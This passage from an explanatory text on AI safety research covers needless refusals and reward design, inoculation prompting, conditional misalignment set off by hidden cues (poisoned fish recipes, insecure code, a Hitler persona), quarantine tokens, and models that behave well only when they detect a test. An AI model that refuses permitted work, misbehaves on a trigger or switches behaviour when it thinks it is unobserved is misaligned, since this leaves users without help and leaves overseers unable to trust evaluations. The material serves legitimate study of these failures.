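Both scores run from 0 to 1 and come from models that judge the final answer. Suppose a full answer to a harmless question scores 1 for both helpfulness and safety, so its reward is 1. A needless refusal is equally safe but might score 0.2 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.2. For a dangerous question, a detailed answer that scores 0 for safety gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, while a general answer that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6. The model being trained can also raise its helpfulness score by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

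Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. Among unsafe answers to questions related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's could cause moderate or high harm. These two released models differed in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of that gap.

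In the controlled comparison, helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale, because useful alternatives replaced bare refusals. The gain on harmless requests was small, so the method did more to improve refusals than to remove mistaken ones. The request itself still matters, since OpenAI's policy calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm.

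*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their answers to a user's purpose when the task stays the same. Its 115 sets of prompts each contain a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Safe answers were scored on helpfulness, and unsafe answers scored 0. The best of 20 models, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42. A model often can't give much useful help with a malicious request, so a perfect score is unrealistic. But the average was only 0.48 on the ambiguous versions, where safe and useful answers are usually possible. The scores come from a single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the models tested.

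Uppaal and colleagues also found that a lack of detail was a poor proxy for safety in the answers. Models often responded to ambiguous requests by staying on the topic but leaving out detailed steps. These answers were often still unsafe, because a general explanation can reveal a weakness or a useful strategy. Answers were much safer when the model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that.

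Separate filters can also judge the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe that did this was almost as resistant to attacks as a classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining a probe with a small external classifier was more robust than the classifier alone in some configurations, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes. The combination needed about one hundredth as much computing power as the classifier alone. The designers set the filters to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. That rate is low overall, but if legitimate questions about dangerous biology made up 0.1% of conversations, a filter could block all of them and still meet the target.

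A filter that can read the model's answer can still be misled by its training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that one widely used dataset labelled every refusal of a harmful request as harmless, and that filters trained on such data had learned to treat signs of refusal as evidence of safety.

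## Confining a behaviour to a marked context

Over-refusal arises because a model connects refusing with the harmless words that appeared in harmful requests. Developers can deliberately use this tendency to connect a behaviour with whatever accompanies it. If their training data contain an unwanted behaviour that they can't easily remove, they can add a marker, such as a phrase or a special token, to the examples that contain it. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the marker and behave well when the marker is absent. The intended condition for the behaviour is then the marker's presence. A false trigger is a conversation without the marker in which the behaviour still appears.

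Developers need such a method when the same examples teach something good and something bad. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) give the example of code that is well documented but has a security hole. If most of the examples are like this, removing them also removes most of the good documentation.

Flawed training data can cause bad behaviour well beyond the flaw itself. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers usually measure it by asking eight open questions from that study, such as how to make a quick buck, and using an AI judge to count the misaligned answers.

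### Inoculation prompting

Two research groups, led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers, introduced *inoculation prompting* in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Developers write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. They put this instruction, the *inoculation prompt*, in front of every training example, usually as a system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's message).
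3. They fine-tune the model on these examples as usual.
4. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

A small calculation shows why asking for the behaviour one wants to prevent can work, though it seems odd. Suppose the log-odds that a model misbehaves are b without an instruction to do so and b + m with it. Before training, the model misbehaves 1% of the time without the instruction, so b is −4.6. Training raises the rate on the training examples to 90%, so b + m must reach 2.2. Since every example contains the instruction, gradient descent changes b and m by equal amounts.

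| Instruction in training | Misbehaviour with it, before training | Misbehaviour without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Meaningless phrase | 1% | 23% |
| Partly effective request | 50% | 3% |
| Fully effective request | 90% | 1% |

If a request already produces the behaviour fully, training has nothing left to change. With a meaningless phrase, training splits the change equally between the phrase and b, so the model gets worse even without the phrase. In both cases, every training example contains the marker, so the data fit both "misbehave when the marker is present" and "always misbehave", and the result depends on where training started.

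The method has worked well in realistic training. Researchers at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, reported in 2025 that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production reinforcement learning setting where the model had learned to reward-hack. They evaluated the model without the inoculation prompt, so the result describes its default behaviour. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has also begun to use the method in training its Claude models.

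*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of the method. The method works only if the instruction can make the model produce the behaviour. It did not stop a safety-trained model from learning hate speech, because the model had refused to write it on request. During reinforcement learning, the instruction can lead the model to try more bad strategies. It can also suppress the good behaviour in the examples along with the bad.

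### Poisoned fish and insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues studied what remains after several such repairs. They use the term *conditional misalignment* for bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains cues, deliberate or not, from the training data.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient or another dangerous step, and every other recipe was safe. They then asked the models the eight standard questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of questions about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The rate for the ordinary versions was 0%. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty,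 was the same as before fine-tuning.

The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. In GPT-4o, the harmless recipes kept the problem from appearing in any test that didn't mention the sea. The training data contained no poisoned answers about business or boredom, so the cue triggered misaligned behaviour beyond harmful recipes.

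A second experiment mixed insecure code with helpful answers from ordinary chat. The cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
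| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when trained on a mix that was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o showed almost none of the behaviour without the cue. With the cue, a larger share of insecure code raised the average rate of the behaviour, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

Training on the insecure code first and the ordinary chat afterwards worked better. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the cue, about ten times the rate without it. Most of those answers came from two of the eight questions.

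### Instructions that set off the opposite of what they say

Inoculation prompting was less effective at confining misalignment to the marked context. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" system prompt. Without a system prompt, the copies showed little misalignment. It returned when the prompt asked for a "maximally truth-seeking AI" or a truthful assistant. The highest misalignment rate among these inoculated models was about 31%. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

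Another experiment mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions that asked for the answer in an unusual format. The answers to those 90 questions matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. When a test question asked for the same format, a model trained on this data without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31% of the time.

The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", varying only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They left one run out of the later analysis because it failed to suppress the persona. Four of the ten models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, and three did so at most 1% of the time.

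Restoring the inoculation prompt brought the rate close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models stayed at 0% and others reached 90%, so a developer who trained and tested only one model could have drawn almost any conclusion about that prompt.

The result for "be funny" is weaker evidence than it looks, because that prompt also raised the rate to 69% in models without inoculation. The result for the inoculation prompt itself is much clearer, because that prompt lowered the rate to 0% in models without inoculation but nearly always produced the behaviour in models with it.

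The effect on broader misalignment was smaller. Without a system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers to 6% of the standard questions, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the rate for inoculated models was 13%.

### Training on the model's own answers

Anthropic's production training differs from these experiments in two ways that could make the boundary tighter. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it wrote itself (*on-policy* training), while the examples above came from elsewhere (*off-policy* training). The production models also wrote out their reasoning before answering.

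To test the first difference, Dubiński and colleagues instructed models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They then fine-tuned each model on either its own wrong answers or another model's, keeping the instruction in place. If a model wrote the answers under the same instruction, the instruction already accounts for them, as in the last row of the calculation above. They ran a similar test with insecure code that users requested for a class. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions when the prompt contained the training instruction or, in the code test, a similar request.

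| Model and data | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trivia with a stricter filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |

On-policy training usually helped, but in one of these comparisons it made almost no difference. On-policy training also stopped the trivia version of GPT-4.1 from reacting to a harmless variant of the instruction and to its opposite. In another test, the researchers sorted wrong answers from five models into five groups by how likely the model being trained was to produce them. Conditional misalignment generally grew as the answers became less likely. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it rose from 0.2% with the most likely group to 8.7% with the fourth. This trend may explain some of the mixed results, because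 the filters changed how much the two sets of answers differed.

Including reasoning traces in the training data also reduced misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from wrong answers that came with another model's reasoning, it gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the training instruction. The rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the answers. They also compare both figures with the 18.4% in the table, but that came from a separate set of answers, so the fairest estimate is that the reasoning roughly halved the rate. The reasoning probably worked by stating an innocent motive, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer.

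These tests used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so they only approximate production training. They make the 75–90% reduction easier to believe, but they don't show how the production models would have behaved under the inoculation prompt or something like it. MacDiarmid's group found a related gap in ordinary safety training, which removed the misalignment caused by reward hacking in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

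### A token whose meaning is taught in advance

An inoculation prompt consists of ordinary words, so other prompts can easily resemble it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this with a *quarantine token*, a new item in the model's vocabulary that no user's text would contain by accident. A new token starts with no meaning, and a meaningless marker inoculates poorly, so they taught the model what the token meant before exposing the model to the bad data.

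They started with a base model with 120 billion parameters, Nemotron 3 Super, and trained it in three stages:

- **Teaching the meaning.** The model read about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly in a special mode, named by the token, and well outside it. The documents explained that researchers used the mode to study bad behaviour. The researchers mixed in the same amount of earlier training data so that the model would not forget what it knew.
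- **Ordinary training.** The model learned to hold conversations from 200,000 examples, none of which contained the token.
- **Bad data behind the marker.** The model learned from 18,447 conversations with risky medical, financial or sports advice. Each had a system prompt that contained the token, in one of 64 wordings. In separate runs, the advice was in plain English, German, capital letters, verse or Shakespearean English, which stood for harmless traits that a developer might want to keep.

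The model never learned to write the token, and developers can block it from doing so, which would prevent it from putting itself into the special mode.

The comparison model had the same system prompts in the last stage but had not been trained on the documents. The researchers tested both models with the plain prompt "You are an AI assistant." They then tested the model that had learned the token's meaning with prompts that instead named a mode in ordinary English.

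| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model, plain prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Taught model, plain prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Taught model, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Taught model, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Taught model, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Teaching the marker's meaning more than halved both rates, and the harmless styles still carried over to ordinary conversations. The marker did not help the comparison model, which had not been trained on the documents, so the small calculation above overestimated how much a meaningless phrase would help. But the word "quarantine" removed all of the gain on risky advice and most of it on broader misalignment. Before the last stage of training, the same four prompts had all produced rates of 0.00 and 0.02, so the words alone were not enough to cause the behaviour.

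The documents used "quarantine" only as part of the token. The model may have learned what the token meant and connected it with English words for similar situations. The test can't confirm this, because every cue had the form "You are an AI assistant in X mode", which also resembled the training prompts. A prompt such as "in French mode" would have shown how much the form contributed. "Quarantine" had a larger effect than "sandbox", so the form can't account for the whole effect.

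O'Brien and colleagues report that ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the new method on risky advice and about equally well on broader misalignment. The result also depended on the set-up. With 1.8 billion tokens of documents instead of 300 million, the rates rose to 0.38 and 0.26. The method was not consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in one with 550 billion.

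Some of the benefit didn't depend on what the documents said about safety. In other versions, the token meant that the model should relate everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it should behave as usual. These versions still lowered the rates by about 9 and 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 32 and 20 points for the versions about unsafe behaviour.

### Why "not" failed to close the gate

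In three runs, the same researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for dangerous advice while the system prompt contained the token. They then told the models that they were *not* in the special mode. One model was misaligned on both risky advice and the standard questions. Another kept giving risky advice but did better on the standard questions. The third improved on both but still misbehaved some of the time.

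The training prompts explain much of this. The token appeared whenever training rewarded dangerous advice, and no prompt included a statement that the mode was inactive. The rules "misbehave if the token is present" and "misbehave if the prompt places you in the mode" therefore earned the same reward. A controller that adds up a weight for each word would treat the negated prompt almost like the original, since training would have given "not" no weight.

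The documents described good behaviour outside the mode, but they also demonstrated the bad behaviour at length. Language models understand negation in many other settings, but O'Brien and colleagues cite a finding called *negation neglect*, in which models learn what a document describes but not that the document denies or restricts it. They suggest this may be why using more documents made the method worse. It could also have made the model less able to tell where the mode ended.

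Training can also attach the behaviour to a feature that nobody chose as a marker. In another version, each request combined a question about something risky with formatting rules, such as avoiding exclamation marks or ending every sentence with a given word. Half the reward was for giving dangerous advice and half was for following the rules. Afterwards, adding new formatting rules to a question made models trained with the quarantine token more likely to misbehave, even when the token was absent.

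The format rules, like the token, had appeared in every rewarded example, so training could link the behaviour to either. Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompts hardly reacted to the rules. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an explicit request for dangerous advice explains the behaviour so well that the format adds little. The token's meaning, by contrast, came from documents the model had seen much earlier, which may have let the format gain more influence over the behaviour.

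### Meaning, wording or internal state

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) argues that models follow a marker's meaning, which would let developers predict most false triggers by reading a prompt. Saxena fine-tuned three open models on harmful medical advice alone, with an instruction in every request to put the answer between start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with that instruction and 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without it. They therefore didn't need harmless examples for contrast to learn to separate the two contexts.

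This separation is surprisingly clean for a marker with no relevant meaning, given that O'Brien's untaught marker had no effect. One difference is that the harmful answers in Saxena's study themselves began and ended with the tags, so the marker was also part of the behaviour. The separation was less clean for financial advice, where the models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction.

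Saxena then reworded the instruction. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the rate fell from 21.8% to 11.2% when the model was told to wrap the response between the tags, and to 10.0% when it was told only to use them. Another version of the model had learned to misbehave when told to start with "it looks like a duck". Its rate was 17.5% with that phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck" and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck".

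He concludes that the model responds to meaning rather than surface form. The tests don't show that, because every rewording of the first instruction kept the tags and every variant of the second kept the word "duck". A model that looked only for the tags or that word would also have reacted. The results do show that the model doesn't need an exact copy of the whole instruction. Separating meaning from wording would require a paraphrase with none of the original words and a prompt with the same words but a different meaning.

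Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, propose a third account, that two prompts may put the model into a similar internal state even when a person would say they differ in both words and meaning. They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on several kinds of bad advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. In the smaller model, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt.

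They tried many other system prompts and recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer. They then measured how closely these activations matched the direction of the average activations from the training examples. For comparison, a separate model scored how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how often they brought back the unwanted behaviour, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation.

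| Unwanted behaviour and model | Closeness of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Some of the prompts about capitals were instructions not to use them. These prompts look much like the inoculation prompt, "You always capitalize your responses", so if the models followed the instructions not to use capitals, that would help explain the negative numbers in the last column.

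The three accounts make different predictions:

| Test prompt | If the model follows meaning | If it follows wording | If it follows closeness in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase in new words | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stays away | Returns if the internal state is similar |
| Negation with the same words | Behaviour stays away | Behaviour returns | Returns if the internal state is similar |
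| Unrelated text with some shared words | Behaviour stays away | Behaviour may return | Returns if the internal state is similar |
| Unrelated text with no shared words | Behaviour stays away | Behaviour stays away | Returns if the internal state is similar |

The result with the negated persona prompt, and much of what happened with the negated token, fits the explanation that the model responds to a prompt's wording. Another result fits the explanation that it responds to meaning. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might. A paraphrase about "a notable figure from the 20th century" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, while deleting "20th-century" from the original kept it away, although nearly all the words were the same. However, deleting "well-known"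 also kept the persona away, and that changes the meaning much less. The truth-seeking prompt that set off misalignment after training on insecure code fits neither explanation well, since it shares little with "malicious, evil assistant" in wording or meaning.

Closeness in activations is consistent with all of these results, but partly because it can't be used to predict anything until someone has measured the model. It may also explain less than it seems to, because activations just before the answer can already reflect what the model is about to do. A prompt that leads to misbehaviour for any reason could therefore produce activations like those in training. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. They also chose the layer with the highest correlation, which can make a result look stronger than it is, although they report using a separate set of prompts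 for that choice.

Most plausibly, no single rule governs these boundaries. Training determines what the model does on the training prompts, and the behaviour may spread to other prompts that have any feature the training prompts share. Which feature matters can depend on the marker, the model and the random seed. Developers can therefore use closeness in activations to rank prompts for testing, even if it doesn't explain why those prompts trigger the behaviour.

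### Adding examples without the marker

If the problem is that every training example carries the marker, developers can add some that don't. Dymkiewicz and colleagues add a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They keep the inoculation prompt on the rest of the data and pair the clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated text, or instructions not to do what the inoculation prompt requests. The clean examples are distinguishing cases for the marker, and their prompts include the negations that earlier training left out.

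Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. In all six set-ups, the unwanted behaviour leaked into ordinary prompts less than with standard inoculation. In one, a model had to learn to answer in French without also learning to write in capitals. On average, the models also kept more of the wanted behaviour. The improvement extended to kinds of prompt that had not appeared with the clean examples, so the models had learned more than a list of safe prompts.

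Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less than giving them varied prompts. When the unwanted behaviour was a poetic style, varied prompts reduced leakage compared with standard inoculation, but giving all the clean examples the same "helpful assistant" prompt increased it. The method depends on identifying clean examples correctly, because mistaking bad examples for clean ones increased leakage substantially. Leaving some clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

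The same researchers also tried to make the unwanted behaviour depend on a password. The inoculation prompt said it applied only when the password was present, and some clean examples had the same prompt with a wrong password. Even the most effective wrong or altered password produced much less of the unwanted behaviour than the right one. A company could then delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model.

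Two other methods deal with the trigger itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes further training that restores the inoculation prompt but uses the model's answers without it as targets. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they first train to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach it while the model learns from the mixed data, then discard it. No phrase was linked to the behaviour in training, so a user's prompt is less likely to resemble a trigger. The simplest version had fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. The version that best preserved the wanted behaviour had more triggers than the simplest one, and the differences in overall performance were uncertain.

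### Whether a leaky boundary is better than none

Defenders of these methods can argue that they prevent most of the harm even when the behaviour leaks out of its marked context, and the figures often support this. In the quarantine experiment, the taught model's rate of risky advice was 0.21 with the plain prompt and 0.51 with the worst cue, compared with 0.49 for the unprotected model. If the unprotected model's rate is the same whatever the cue, the taught model does better on average unless the worst cue appears in more than 93% of conversations (0.28/0.30). Inoculation can also help when the cue is present. When the test prompt included a classroom explanation, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 64.1% of the time if it had been trained on insecure code without that explanation, and 8.0% of the time if it had been trained with it.

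The Hitler experiment is less favourable. Inoculation lowered the rate of the behaviour from 31% to almost 0% without a system prompt, but raised it from 0% to almost 100% with the inoculation prompt. The inoculated model would show the behaviour more often overall if that prompt appeared in more than about 24% of the relevant conversations. Ordinary users would rarely write the prompt by chance, but someone who wanted the behaviour could use it every time.

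These averages also assume that a developer would release either model. A model that gives risky advice half the time would probably fail its first safety test, and the developer would retrain it. A model that misbehaves only with a cue could pass the same test and reach the public, even if it never changes its behaviour because it suspects a test. The boundary can therefore lower the risk from each model and still increase the risk from the models that people use. Dubiński and colleagues accept that the interventions may be beneficial, provided that developers don't treat a pass on a standard test as proof that the misalignment is gone.

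Clean data remain the better choice if developers have enough. In experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, models trained entirely on clean examples leaked less on average than those trained with the improved form of inoculation. But when only the 5% of clean examples were available, training on those alone preserved much less of the wanted behaviour, so a marker is most useful when clean data are scarce. A deliberate marker also has an advantage over an accidental one, because its developers at least know which phrase to test around, while developers who had overlooked the poisoned recipes would have no reason to ask the model about fishing trips.

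## Testing which condition a controller follows

A developer who suspects a particular proxy can test for it with a few hundred cases built to separate it from the intended condition.

### The four combinations

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's databases, and a trained gate decides when the agent must wait for a person's approval. The gate receives each command and a list of current backups. It should pause any command that would destroy data that has no backup. In the training data, nearly all such commands contained the word "delete", and few other commands did.

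The developers start by listing whatever else went along with dangerous commands in the training data, such as the word "delete", the length of the command and the names of certain databases. They test "delete" first. They write 200 scenarios with four versions each, in which the command either deletes a table or overwrites it with blanks, and the list either includes a backup of that table or doesn't. Nothing else changes. With invented results, these are the numbers of commands that the gate paused, out of 200 in each cell:

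| | "Delete" | "Overwrite" |
|---|---|---|
| No backup (should pause) | 196 | 62 |
| Backup exists (should not pause) | 150 | 6 |

The gate should pause when there is no backup, and it does so for 98% of the deletions but only 31% of the overwrites. It should not pause when there is a backup, but it still does for 75% of the deletions and 3% of the overwrites. Changing only the word therefore shifts the pause rate by 67 to 72 percentage points, while changing only the backup shifts it by 23 to 28. The gate uses both but relies mostly on the word.

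The controller's accuracy is 97.5% on the two cells where the word and the condition agree, and 28% on the two where they disagree. An ordinary test set would consist almost entirely of cases where they agree.

The matched versions also let the developers count how often changing the word reverses the gate's decision. Overall pause rates can hide these reversals. If the gate paused 50 scenarios only with "delete" and another 50 only with "overwrite", the rates for the two words would be equal, even though changing the word reversed the decision in 100 scenarios.

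An edit can change more than the tester intends. "Overwrite" is longer than "delete" and may be rarer in such commands, so the developers should try other verbs too. They should also make irrelevant edits, such as renaming a table, and measure how often these reverse a decision. Finally, they should check that the gate's input contains the backup list, since no gate could tell the two rows apart without it.

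To predict errors in use, the developers have to weight the cells by how common they are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 real commands have no backup, split evenly between deletions and overwrites. The other 9,900 have backups and consist of 900 deletions and 9,000 overwrites. The gate would miss about 36 of the 100 dangerous commands and pause 945 safe ones. About 270 of those pauses would come from overwrites with a backup, which have a false-trigger rate of only 3% but make up most of the commands. The developers should report missed cases and needless pauses separately, since a missed case can destroy a database while a needless pause delays work by a few minutes.

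### What a clean random test establishes

If distinguishing cases make up 1 in 1,000 commands, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a gate that gets every distinguishing case wrong would pass such a test about that often. The developers would need nearly 3,000 random commands for a 95% chance of including at least one distinguishing case, whereas the 800 constructed commands include 400 of them.

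Tests without a failure can only put an upper limit on a gate's failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, since a gate with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 less than 5% of the time.

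That bound is correct even for a gate that fails every distinguishing case, since its overall failure rate is only 0.1%. But the bound holds only for the mix of commands the developers sampled. If a software update made 30% of commands distinguishing cases, that gate's failure rate would rise to 30%.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of the same 20 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 20 tests, for which the bound is about 14%. Choosing among many versions also weakens the result. If 20 versions each have a failure rate of 0.3%, about one of them should pass all 1,000 tests by luck. Passing 100 tests that distinguish the proxy from the condition gives a looser bound of 3%, but it applies to the cases where following the proxy would do harm.

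### Audits, baselines and internal features

A label audit can show whether the training labels follow the proxy. For the database gate, auditors would try to restore each backup instead of judging the command by its wording. They would concentrate on deletions with backups and overwrites without them. Even if the labels are perfect, the gate may have learned the proxy, as the network did when it sorted stars from moons by location. Auditors can also make the same mistakes as the annotators, as they might have with the tweets in African American English.

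A simple baseline can show that a test set fails to distinguish the condition from a proxy. If the rule "pause when the command contains 'delete'" scores 98%, then a score of 98% for the gate is no evidence that it checks for backups. Wang and colleagues compared probes with a word-counting classifier in this way. A baseline trained on the commands alone, without the backup lists, can reveal many proxies at once, including some that nobody has named. A high baseline score shows that the test is inadequate, but the gate may still follow the condition. Even when the baseline scores low, the gate may pass the test by using a proxy too complicated for the baseline to learn.

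To test what information a network uses, researchers strengthen or weaken an internal feature and watch whether the output changes. A probe shows only what information the network's activations contain. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers picked features that had become much more prominent during alignment training and suppressed some of them. When they suppressed a feature for "fake or suspicious content", the model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more.

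This is good evidence that the feature affected behaviour, but its name is a person's interpretation. A feature that responds to suspicious content could also help a model recognise a scam, so some of the extra misbehaviour may have occurred because the model became less cautious in general. An intervention that had no effect would also be hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in another feature.

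### Proxies that nobody has named

A tester who has never thought of "delete" won't build the four combinations for it. Several methods search for candidates instead of relying on guesses:

- **Disagreement.** Developers train several versions of the gate from different random starting points and look for unlabelled commands on which they disagree. Someone then establishes the right answer for those. This fails if every version learns the same proxy, as the networks that all read the digit and ignored the vehicle did.
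- **Automatic edits.** A program makes thousands of small changes and records which ones reverse a decision, much as Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of 71,583 words. It can find only the kinds of change that somebody programmed.
- **Changes during training.** The Sonnet 4.5 researchers let training point out the candidates, by looking for features that had become more prominent. Someone still has to work out what each feature responds to.
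- **Real cases.** *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking conversations from a recent model's real use, with identifying details removed, and having a new model continue them. This brings in combinations that no tester would have invented, though rare ones remain rare.

For an AI judge, developers can also rank the patterns they find by exposure. No search can guarantee a complete list, so developers have to keep examining errors after release.

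### When the test itself is the cue

Tests often share features, such as tidy wording, invented company names or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. A model can learn to behave well only when it detects these features, using them as a proxy for the situations that call for good behaviour. It can then fail to behave well in real use, where the features are often absent and nobody is scoring the answers.

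Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the problem. A test E lets the evaluator observe a finite set of interactions. In each step i, the model receives an input oᵢ and takes an action aᵢ, with a probability π that can depend on the history h so far and on a signal z, which is anything the model can observe that correlates with being in a test. The probability of a complete record is the average, over the values of z that occur in the test, of the product over all steps of

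P(oᵢ | h) × π(aᵢ | h, oᵢ, z)

The evaluator's procedure determines the first factor, and the model determines the second. If two models have the same π throughout the test, each possible record has the same probability for both models. No method of scoring the records can distinguish the models, even if one misbehaves everywhere outside the test.

The proof is short because the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, that two such models exist. The theorem would hold for any finite test of any system, with or without signs of testing. Those signs matter because a model can use them to determine when to switch its behavior, and because more tests with the same signs would not expose the switch. Like the impossibility theorem about honest reporting, this theorem does not establish how likely the bad case is.

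Santos-Grueiro illustrates it with a simulated agent that crosses a grid containing lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge. In use, they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, these were the failure rates:

| Agent | Test layouts | Layouts in use |
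|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Running 100,000 tests did not expose the second agent, but testing it on a few layouts without guardrails would have. Testing the four combinations works here because the tester can remove the cue. The combinations are harder to build when nobody knows which cues a model uses.

He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to output one label when a system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced real use. With the trained wording, the model chose the right label every time on new requests. When he paraphrased the announcements, only 15.9% of 2,880 outputs were right, and two thirds contained no valid label. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were the evaluation label, whichever setting the paraphrase described. The model's ability to switch labels depended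 on the trained wording.

Santos-Grueiro argues that this success with ordinary fine-tuning undermines the hope that training favours simpler, consistent behaviour. But the model was explicitly trained to switch, using examples of both settings, so the experiment shows only that a small model can learn to switch when taught.

A second result limits how much a model's behavior can differ between tests and real use when signs of testing are weak. Suppose half of all cases are tests, and let I be the information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about whether a case is a test. For any kind of action, the difference between its rates in tests and in real use is at most √(2I). A single cue that is right 60% of the time has I = 0.020, which limits the difference to about 20 percentage points. A model that misbehaved whenever that cue pointed to real use would do so in 60% of real cases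 and 40% of tests, so testers would almost certainly notice. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, it would misbehave in 99% of real cases and 1% of tests. Because the bound concerns averages, it does little to rule out misbehavior triggered by a sign that appears in one real conversation in 10,000 and never in tests.

### How often models recognise tests

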